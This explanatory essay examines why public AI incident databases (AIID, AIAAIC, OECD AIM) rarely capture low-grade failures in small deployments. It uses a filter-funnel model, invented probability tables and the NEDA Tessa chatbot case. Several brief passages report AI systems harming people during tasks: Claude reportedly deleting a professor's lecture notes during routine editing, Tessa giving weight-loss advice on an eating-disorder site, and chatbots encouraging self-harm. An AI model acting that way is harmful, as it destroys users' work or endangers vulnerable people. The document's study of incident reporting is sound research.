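# What AI incident databases miss about failures in small deployments

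## Incident databases, small deployments and low-grade failures

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Researchers, product developers and policymakers consult them to learn how AI systems fail in ordinary use and to avoid repeating others' mistakes. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All three draw on published material, which for the AIID and AIM is mostly news articles.

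Many AI errors never reach a newspaper. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic with four staff puts an AI booking assistant on its website, and for a month the assistant tells some patients to come an hour late. The patients miss their slots, the receptionist apologises and rebooks them, and the clinic loses a few fees before somebody finds the wrong setting and corrects it. The receptionist remembers the episode, and the company that sold the assistant may have a support ticket about it. Whether it would also appear in a public database depends on what each database counts as an incident and how reports could reach it.

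### The three databases

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, launched the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. The project was modelled on transport safety, and its *About* page compares it with the records of the US Federal Aviation Administration and with FARS, the US register of fatal road crashes. A companion page, *Defining an "AI Incident"*, explains that in aviation an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns a crew member. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly, according to the AIID, because the industry archives and studies both accidents and incidents.

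The AIID resembles the US aviation database more in its purpose than in its source material. The aviation database takes in flight logs and the findings of expert investigators. The AIID has neither, and its editors start from material that has already been published.

Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC Repository in 2019. According to the *AIAAIC Repository* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, it began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource. beSpacific, a research blog, reproduced an older count of more than 1,000 entries. The original focus on reputation is still partly visible in *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, the form anyone can use to propose an entry. The form particularly invites events that did demonstrable harm and events in which a system's opacity contributed to a controversy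 or backlash, which a few missed physiotherapy appointments would not cause.

The first phase of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) began in 2023. The OECD wanted evidence for policymakers and started with press reports because, according to its *AI Incidents* overview, "many other incidents are not disclosed publicly". The subtitle on AIM's front page accurately describes it as an "Automated media discourse monitor".

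### What counts as an incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions that AIM uses. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Financial losses count as harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum amount, so under this definition the clinic's lost fees are enough to make its month of wrong times an AI incident.

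The AIID's short definition of an incident is about as broad. It covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. Risks that have not yet led to an event, such as an unexploited security flaw, go into a separate class of "issues".

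In daily work the editors follow a longer, narrower rulebook, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They look for a specific event and an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped to cause the harm, which editors check by considering whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. At least one source must support the essentials. The harm need not be grave. A court filing that somebody had to correct can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. But the guide separates harm from "ordinary friction", such as a user's annoyance or a product that fails to answer. Even thousands of reports that a chatbot is offline do not make an incident unless the outage had some documented consequence.

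The clinic's case is borderline. A patient who came at the wrong time and got a new slot the next morning was only inconvenienced, but an AIID editor could accept the case as an incident if the patient lost a day's wages or had treatment delayed by several weeks.

The databases also differ on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards, while the AIID treats them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The guide also gives the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer with a cloned voice. In December 2026 AIM listed a very similar event from Miaoli in Taiwan, where bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old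 man from sending money to a fraudster who used AI-generated photographs. This is a hazard under the OECD's written definition, but AIM's software labelled it an incident and described the harm as "narrowly averted". AIM's incident count therefore includes some events in which the harm did not happen.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AIID depends on people to submit incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow the press in other languages. Daniel Atherton, the project's lead editor, does a large part of the work. Its leaderboard credits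 him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors combined and 93 for the next named person.

An editor first checks whether the event already has a record. If it does, the new article becomes another "report" under that incident. The guide gives preference to primary public documents, such as a court filing or a company's own disclosure, and allows a first-hand social media post where no other direct evidence exists. The project encourages people to submit an event whenever they are in doubt, but every source must be public, so the clinic's receptionist could not just write in with what she knows. She would first have to publish an account somewhere, under her own name or her employer's, and then submit the link.

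AIM has no contributors, although the OECD plans to open it to submissions. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm from three articles, which the software picks by the ranking of their outlets within each country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model checks whether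 any of them describes the same event.

AIM can add articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose that span to capture the peak of coverage, and accepts that a later article is likely to become a separate event. Lawsuits and long retrospective pieces appear months or years afterwards, so this can create many duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched AIM for cases in which US chatbot users received responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

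### What the totals measure

In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, by the count of Mengesha and colleagues, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026, AIM's front page showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards together, up from about 18,935 in mid-November, or about 30 new entries a day. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 109 new AIID incident numbers for February to April, and Atherton's next roundup reported 148 for May to July. At these rates, AIM adds as many entries in four or five days as the AIID does in three months.

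The two probably draw on much the same press, so most of this gap must come from method. AIM's entries for 4 and 5 December 2026 include, as hazards, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and a speech about AI risks by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. A fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000 appears twice, under different titles.

AIID incident numbers don't give a count of failures either. On 21 September 2026 the highest number on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the project's front page, was 1697. When editors discover that two records describe one event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other, so the true total is lower than the latest number. But a single record may cover hundreds of instances of the same harm. The numbers also don't follow the order of events. In September 2026 the editors added a record about a Kansas police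 officer who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, based on an article from October 2022. A quarter with many new records can therefore mean that more went wrong or that the editors worked through a backlog of old articles.

### Low-grade failures and small deployments

A low-grade failure is an AI error that does little harm each time it happens but may recur widely, such as a wrong booking, a misquoted price or a mistake that takes an hour to fix. A small deployment is an AI system that a small organisation runs for a limited number of people, usually with nobody assigned to monitor it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a clinic that uses a booking assistant. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that makes the AI model or product. A booking assistant can have two developers, the firm that sells it and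 the company that trained the language model inside it.

Minor failures and small businesses do appear in the databases. In November 2026 AIM recorded as an incident that Anthropic's assistant Claude had deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus during a routine editing task, but the professor recovered the files. AIM also lists the case of a fabric brand owner in Ho Chi Minh City who used ChatGPT to copy a designer's patterns and faced prosecution for it. The AIID's Incident 1695 concerns a patient's first appointment with a urologist in Australia. An AI scribe, a program that transcribes consultations, reportedly added a false statement about psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. The error was small in scale but serious for the patient, and it entered the database after the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story on it. These cases show that the databases' rules allow small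 events to be included, but not how many similar events went unreported.

"Small" can refer to the organisation, the number of people the system reaches, or the damage from one error, and these vary independently. The table compares the clinic with three harder cases, all invented.

| Case | Organisation | People within reach | Cost of one error | Small deployment? | Low-grade failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
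| Clinic's assistant gives wrong times for a month | Small | A few hundred | Usually small | Yes | Yes, unless a patient comes to real harm |
| One-person company's app with a million users | Very small | A million | Depends on the app | No | Depends on the app |
| Large hospital's trial of an AI tool on one ward | Large | A few dozen | Possibly grave | No | Only if the error is minor |
| The same pricing error at ten thousand shops | Small, many times over | Each shop's own customers | Small | Yes, ten thousand of them | Yes, each time |

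The definition of a small deployment requires both a small organisation and a limited number of people, so it excludes the one-person company and the hospital ward. The company, like the clinic, has nobody whose job is to watch the system, but its million users write reviews and complain on forums, where a journalist can find them. Few people on the ward could witness an error, but the hospital is likely to have safety staff and a procedure for reporting mistakes, and a wrong dose is as dangerous on a small ward as on a big one.

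The shops are harder to classify. If each spends one hour a month correcting the error, the total is 10,000 hours, roughly the working time of sixty full-time employees, but each shopkeeper sees only one lost hour. The developer, if it keeps logs, may be the only party able to notice the total. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call this problem "multiplicity": when millions of people use one language model, even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of them. The AIID's remedy is the "variant", a distinct incident that shares its system, causes and type of harm with a known one, so that editors need not treat every repetition as new. Variants do not help when each repetition is only a minor inconvenience, because there is no known incident to attach them to. The AIID files a study that reports the pattern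 without identifiable cases under "issues".

Perset and Aranda's definition makes more allowance for accumulation. It includes the words "series of events" because, they note, smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. A month of lost hours across ten thousand shops could therefore qualify. But AIM's software sorts only what Event Registry delivers, so the losses would appear in the monitor only after a news outlet had written about the pattern.

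## The steps between a failure and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable (detection), and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Someone must make a record that survives (recording), and the record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). A failure that stops at any filter leaves no entry, so users of the database cannot tell that it happened.

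The events most likely to reach a database are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, and they harm English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral until the company issues a statement. Their example of an event that will probably be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to pursue the case, and the model is eventually replaced without anyone naming the pattern. The booking assistant that sent a physiotherapy clinic's patients an hour late did far less harm than the credit model, but its failure was just as undramatic and left almost as little trace.

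### Detection, attribution and recording

When an AI assistant books the wrong appointment time, it sends a normal confirmation, and the error shows only when the patient arrives. A large company can search for such errors by logging conversations and checking a sample, but small organisations rarely do. In a 2025 industry survey from Gradient Flow, 48% of all organisations monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in how a system performs), compared with 9% of small companies. Part of this gap may be because small companies had less to monitor. Only 4% of them ran more than one generative AI system, compared with 19% of large enterprises.

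Specialists find monitoring difficult too. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes practitioners who repeatedly ask for guidance.

Errors are even harder to detect when a deployment handles few cases. If the assistant gets one booking in 500 wrong, a clinic that takes 300 bookings a month would have an error about every seven weeks, too rarely for a receptionist to connect one with the next.

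Even when the receptionist notices a mistake, she may not know the cause. The patient may have misread the message, or a colleague may have moved the appointment. She would need the assistant's log to find out, and in a clinic with four staff, perhaps nobody knows it exists. Larger organisations have similar trouble. The OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026) summarises a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, in which most European organisations could not quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system or explain its failure. A small business may not even know a product it uses contains AI, because a supplier can add it in an update.

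Once the receptionist has found the cause, she types the right time over the wrong one, which destroys the evidence, and apologises to the patient. A large firm would probably have a ticket system that kept a record of the error whether or not anyone thought it important. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap* reports that 36% of small firms have an incident response plan. This figure apparently comes from the same survey as Gradient Flow's figure of 54% for all organisations. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Having a response plan is also only a rough guide to whether staff write down minor errors.

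### Disclosure and the fear of lawsuits

When McGregor began work on the AIID in 2018, he hoped that companies and governments would collect their own incident data and share it. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) puts much of the blame on liability. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a company's internal list of AI incidents is a list of harms that the other side can demand through discovery, the legal process for obtaining relevant documents. An honest account of what went wrong and why would therefore help the plaintiff's lawyers as well as the company's engineers. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

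Companies track failures under other names. McGregor calls user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws "incident analogues", because they serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm or an incident. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

This advice is of little use to a firm without a legal department. The clinic has no lawyer to warn its receptionist against putting things in writing or to carry out McGregor's remedy, and hiring one could easily cost more than the fees the clinic lost. The owner probably sees no point in publicizing a fault that is already fixed, and would rather not embarrass the clinic in front of its few hundred patients. Fear of legal discovery is a less likely reason for the clinic's silence, since few people would sue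 over a missed physiotherapy appointment. The law does not compel disclosure. As McGregor notes, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only in the most serious or safety-critical cases.

Some small firms may be more reluctant than big companies to keep a written account of a failure, because a single claim could ruin them. An accountant could lose the practice, for example, if an AI tool's error costs a client a large sum.

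McGregor's argument applies most clearly to the developer that sells the booking assistant. If the developer used its support tickets to add up the losses of thousands of small customers, the resulting document would help anyone preparing a joint claim. McGregor reasons from incentives and does not measure how many disclosures liability prevents. If he is right, liability discourages the developer from publishing the failure, and the clinic has no reason to publish it either.

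### News value and scope

A disclosed failure usually has to interest a journalist before a news-sourced database can record it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, expect such databases to favour incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story, or involve serious and measurable harm such as a death. A well-known name also helps. Millions of people use ChatGPT and may want to read about its mistakes, but few readers have heard of the clinic or its booking assistant. The clinic's story also has no victim with whom readers would sympathise for long.

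News coverage of a type of failure can fade as its novelty wears off. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a paper by business students at George Washington University, groups the AIID's news reports by subject and year. Robot accidents were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. By 2019 attention had moved from these accidents, which affected relatively few people, to matters with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI multiplied in 2023. Chen and colleagues interpret these changes as shifts in journalistic focus, and it is unlikely that robot accidents stopped in 2019. However, their method can't fully separate journalists' interests from changes in the technology or in what contributors submitted, and they attribute a dip in 2022 to the database's own data collection.

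A failure that makes the news may still not reach a database. A story in a local weekly gets into AIID only if a contributor reads it, and an article that blames "the clinic's computer" might not be tagged as AI-related, which it must be to reach AIM. News coverage can also produce entries that describe no particular failure. For example, AIM has an entry for the ISACA poll, but not necessarily for any of the malfunctions the respondents had in mind.

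The last filter is scope. Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error or an "issue". If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court case, the event becomes an incident when the lawyer files a document citing it, but usually not if the lawyer spots the invention in a private draft. This rule suits a database of harms, but it tends to exclude the errors that careful small organisations catch. A receptionist who checks every booking will detect more of the assistant's errors than one who doesn't, but fewer of them will qualify as incidents because she corrects them before anyone travels.

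### A worked example

Mengesha and colleagues write that biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively", but they do not quantify the filters. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Filter | Large consumer chatbot | Small deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
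| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| **All six** | **0.146** | **0.00018** | **about 800** |

About one in seven of the large chatbot's failures becomes an entry, compared with one in 5,600 failures in small deployments. The differences at most steps are modest, but they multiply into a large gap. Even a twofold advantage at each of the six steps would make the large chatbot's failures 64 times as likely to be recorded.

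Each number is a conditional probability, which means that it applies only to failures that have passed all the earlier filters. The capture figure of 0.05, for example, means that a database picks up one in twenty of the small-deployment failures that someone has already noticed, traced to AI, recorded and disclosed. In symbols, with D for detection, A for attribution and R for recording, the calculation begins

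P(D) × P(A given D) × P(R given D and A)

and continues in the same way through the other three filters. The filters do not have to be independent of one another for this to be correct. It would be a mistake, however, to measure each rate separately among all failures and multiply the results. A serious injury is easier to notice than a wrong booking, more likely to be written down and more attractive to a newspaper. When the same events tend to pass several filters, multiplying the separate rates makes the chance of an entry look smaller than it is.

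The example also shows that a single improvement would still leave a large gap. If small organisations disclosed half of their recorded failures instead of a tenth, the chance of an entry would rise from 0.00018 to 0.0009, and the gap would still be about 160-fold. If they detected, attributed and recorded failures as well as the large company but still disclosed only a tenth, the gap would be 75-fold. Matching the large company on both disclosure and capture would reduce it to about 16-fold.

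These results assume the other factors stay the same, which is probably too optimistic. If a campaign persuaded more small firms to disclose their failures, many of the added disclosures would be dull, and journalists would ignore a larger share of them. The capture figure would then fall below 0.05, and the gap would remain wider than 160.

This gap matters when comparing entries. With these invented probabilities, 100 entries about large chatbots would represent about 690 real failures, while one entry about a small deployment would represent about 5,600.

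### The eating-disorder helpline chatbot

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* shows how a failure at a fairly small organisation can pass every filter. It concerns Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The tax filings in ProPublica's *National Eating Disorders Association* show revenue of about $3.1 million for 2022. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that six paid employees and about 200 volunteers ran the charity's helpline, which had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. Tessa had far fewer users, a little over 2,500 in total. But NEDA, unlike the clinic, was a national organisation and well known in its field.

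Researchers had built Tessa, with funding from NEDA, to choose only from prewritten responses. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, a 2022 study with 2,409 users included a review of more than 52,000 comments, partly to find inappropriate responses. Few small deployers could carry out such a review. Cass, the company that operated Tessa free of charge, then added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the charity was never told.

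People noticed problems well before the failure that became Incident 545. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, took screenshots of Tessa advising her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with healthy ones. NEDA passed them on, and the wording was quickly removed. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and Cass dealt with it at once. On 31 March NEDA told its helpline volunteers that the helpline would close. One volunteer who then tried Tessa told KFF Health News that it had given her links unrelated to her questions.

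Ostroff's complaint passed the detection and recording filters, but attribution is still disputed. Rauws said the snack advice came from Tessa's prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original design team, denied that her team had written it. The early 2023 failure stopped at disclosure. Rauws declined to describe it, citing the user's privacy, and Thompson said she did not know which event he meant.

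On 24 May 2023 NPR, the US public radio network, reported that NEDA was closing its helpline after more than 20 years. Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder and worked as a consultant in the field, heard that NEDA was promoting Tessa and tried it. Tessa's replies included a statement that she could lose one to two pounds a week and advice to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram, where a NEDA vice president called her account "a flat out lie". After Maxwell produced screenshots, the vice president apologised and then deleted the comments. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice from Tessa and also posted screenshots. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than a day after it received Maxwell's screenshots.

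Maxwell's professional and personal experience helped her recognise the advice as dangerous, although she said it might sound harmless to most people. Her screenshots settled what would otherwise have been her word against the charity's. She didn't work for NEDA or Cass, so she had neither organisation's reasons for staying silent. It was less clear at first whether the failure could be attributed to AI. Thompson told the Daily Dot that Tessa was an "algorithmic program" and "not a highly functional AI system". Many news outlets still called it an AI chatbot, and Rauws later confirmed that the upgrade had included generative AI.

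By the time Maxwell posted, journalists were already following the story. The helpline staff had recently unionised, and former workers accused NEDA of replacing them in retaliation, which it denied. One of the 46 reports attached to Incident 545, a Vice article about the dismissals, came out before Maxwell's conversation with Tessa. The story now also had an identifiable person and a chatbot that gave weight-loss tips on an eating-disorder charity's website, and ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the BBC all covered it. Ostroff's complaint seven months earlier had none of these advantages.

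The scope filter is the least clear. The AIID lists "people with eating disorders" as the harmed party, but Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot. Maxwell pointed out that outsiders could not know how many of the 2,500 users had received similar advice. Under Atherton and McGregor's current guide, editors assessing harmful chatbot answers should look for reliance, psychological injury or a credible path to harm, among other things. Weight-loss advice on a website for people with eating disorders could credibly lead to harm. If two testers had got a wrong price from a shop's chatbot, an editor would probably have classed it as a product error.

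## Whether the databases lean towards large firms and newsworthy harms

News-sourced databases are likely to favour well-known companies and dramatic harms because of the filters between a failure and a database entry. Several researchers have counted which companies, contributors and subjects appear in the entries. These counts are easy to misread, since a company may appear often simply because many people use its products.

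### Which companies appear

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AIID on 10 March 2025. They used Google searches to compile a list of 16 "Big Tech" names. The list covers 12 companies, including OpenAI and Tesla, because some names belong to the same company (Alphabet, Google and YouTube, for example). At least one of these companies developed or deployed the AI system in 35% of the incidents.

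The paper also reports a figure of 68%, which appears to be the share of Big Tech's incidents where the developer and deployer are the same organisation. It could also be read as Big Tech's share of all such incidents, but the paper's other numbers fit only the first reading. Users came to harm in 174 of the incidents where a Big Tech company had both roles, which the paper gives as 76%. There must therefore be about 229 of these incidents, which is 68% of Big Tech's 337. Since the developer and deployer are the same in almost 45% of all incidents, Big Tech accounts for a little over half of those.

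A Big Tech incident can involve a small deployment. If the physiotherapy clinic's booking assistant ran on an OpenAI model, and the AIID's record named OpenAI as a developer, the clinic's month of wrong times would count towards the 35%. At most about 108 incidents in the sample could be of this mixed kind. Richards and colleagues describe a group of incidents in which other businesses or individuals deployed a large company's language model, and they found no response from a Big Tech company to any of them. One concerned *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned for transphobic and homophobic dialogue.

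Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted deployers separately for the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Tesla was the deployer in 39 incidents, Facebook in 36, Google in 28, Amazon in 21, OpenAI in 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 12. Together these six account for at most 24% of the incidents. The deployer was unknown in another 23 incidents, and the rest involved many other deployers.

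*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. It merges the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM into one set of 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM. Two AI models did most of the classification, and the main one agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They therefore looked for incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found 2,230. Of these, 1,901 had suitable filings from both before and after the incident. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of those 1,901 incidents.

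This percentage is not strong evidence that a few very large companies dominate the databases, because few small businesses file with the SEC, so the matching removed most of them before the count. The five companies account for about 1,445 incidents, or 16% of the full 9,001. Even if all 329 incidents without suitable filings also belonged to them, their share would be only about 20%.

The 6,771 incidents with no SEC-registered company are not mainly about small firms either. OpenAI, which the sample excludes as a private company, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the excluded companies. Scams and other malicious uses account for 3,828 entries, of which 1,706 have no organisation recorded as the system's provider or deployer.

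None of these three studies records how many people a deployer employs or how many its system reaches. They show that a few large companies appear very often, but not what share of entries concerns small deployments.

Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. This figure does not include blog posts, statements to journalists or submissions to the databases. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may be too small to matter next to Alphabet's revenue. Minor failures at very large companies are therefore unlikely to appear in their filings.

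Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent "large, English-speaking AI actors". They state this as a limitation and infer it from the databases' reliance on the media, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

### Who chooses the entries

The AIID's contents depend on a small group of people. Its 123 named contributors account for most of the submissions. Agarwal and Nene found that seven names accounted for about 70% of the incidents in 2024, though one of these was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, and another was the rival database AIAAIC. Four individuals had submitted about half of all incidents. According to Richards and colleagues, most contributors submit only one report, and the most active ones are or were AIID editors.

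A few people's interests can change what the AIID seems to show. It has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suggest that ShotSpotter may be prominent because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. ShotSpotter is not on their Big Tech list, so these editors may have raised the profile of a smaller company.

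The lean towards large firms more likely comes from what contributors read. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the Guardian supplied the most reports (143), followed by The Verge (95) and the New York Times (94). The Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC were also near the top. These outlets have national or international audiences and would rarely report a clinic's booking errors. AIM has no submitters, but the OECD describes its sources as "reputable international news outlets", which suggests a similar gap in local news.

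The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about ending searches for articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The 46 reports about the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa therefore partly reflect how long someone spent searching.

### Which harms attract coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some receive attention intermittently and others are declining. Because these are shares, a theme can decline even if journalists report on it as often as before. For example, if deepfake stories double while privacy stories stay at 100 a month, privacy's share falls.

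The kinds of incidents in the AIID have also changed. TIME reported that incidents involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while incidents in which malicious actors used AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Cases arising from people's interactions with AI, such as "ChatGPT psychosis", also rose. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were more prominent. Some of this must reflect real changes, since few people could produce a convincing deepfake before generative AI became widely available.

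Incident totals in the OECD's *AIM* appear to follow the general volume of AI news. On the monitor's front page, the OECD says that incidents have attracted more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In a talk about the monitor, its OECD team described the number of incidents as stable relative to all AI-related events. The two statements may cover different periods or count incidents differently. By either account, incidents have not grown faster than AI news as a whole.

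Comparing the entries with an outside estimate of the same kind of failure would give better evidence of a lean towards newsworthy harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They combined estimates of the number of US chatbot users with OpenAI's published data on how often its models responded badly and on the proportion of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent (0.15%).

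AIM contained one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, excluding duplicates and general articles. Most of the matching entries concerned actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed or the general tendency of chatbots to give such answers. The estimate of millions of conversations is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's percentages hold for every other chatbot. Part of the gap also comes from the databases' definitions, which may exclude a bad answer that led to no harm. But the difference between millions of estimated conversations and four individual cases over the two years clearly shows that this kind of failure seldom enters the record unless somebody is hurt.

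### Shares and rates

A share describes what part of the entries concerns a company or type of failure. A rate describes how often a system fails for a given amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw incident counts mix three things: the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use and the tendency of people to report it. As a formula, this is

entries = exposure × failure rate × coverage

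Exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, such as bookings made or miles driven. Coverage is the share of real incidents that the database records. A company can have many entries because its failure rate, exposure or coverage is high. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among the cases where a Big Tech company was both developer and deployer. Determining whether Tesla's system crashes more often than a rival's would require the miles each had driven and some assurance that journalists report both companies' crashes equally.

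The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. In the self-harm estimate, conversations with a harmful answer rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, but all conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The chatbots' estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%.

The same formula applies to the suggestion that routine failures lose their news value as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, compared AIID incidents with business spending on access to leading AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their earlier level. This could mean that AI became more than ten times safer per dollar spent, if coverage stayed constant, or that the AIID's coverage fell by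 more than nine-tenths, if the failure rate stayed constant.

Trout and colleagues think that systems became more reliable and that under-reporting grew, each to some extent. Greater public interest in AI can increase reporting, but they suspect that growing under-reporting "heavily dominates" this effect. They also built a broader index from AIID incidents, lawsuits and the safety reports of OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared it with several measures of use. Incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of the 2023 level, or 31% without the AIID data. Some of the decline therefore appears in sources that do not depend on journalists, which supports the view that systems became more reliable.

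However, the company reports count prevented misuse as well as actual harm, and there are only three annual data points. Spending is also a poor measure of small businesses' use. It is plausible that coverage is shrinking, but this comparison can't confirm it.

### Exposure by size of organisation

The dominance of large firms in the entries does not by itself show that the databases neglect small deployments, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Small deployments are underrepresented only if they account for a larger share of real failures than of entries. Testing this would require knowing how much AI use takes place in small deployments and how often those systems fail.

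The table shows how much depends on these two numbers. It assumes a database of 100 entries, 80 about large firms and 20 about small deployments. All the figures are invented.

| Small deployments' share of AI use | Their failure rate compared with large firms | Their coverage compared with large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The same | 4.75 times as high |
| 20% | The same | The same |
| 20% | Twice as high | Half as high |
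| 50% | The same | A quarter as high |
| 50% | Twice as high | An eighth as high |

The entries are identical in every row. In the first row, small deployments account for a far larger share of entries than of failures. In the last, the database leaves out most of the small-deployment failures that it would have recorded at a large firm.

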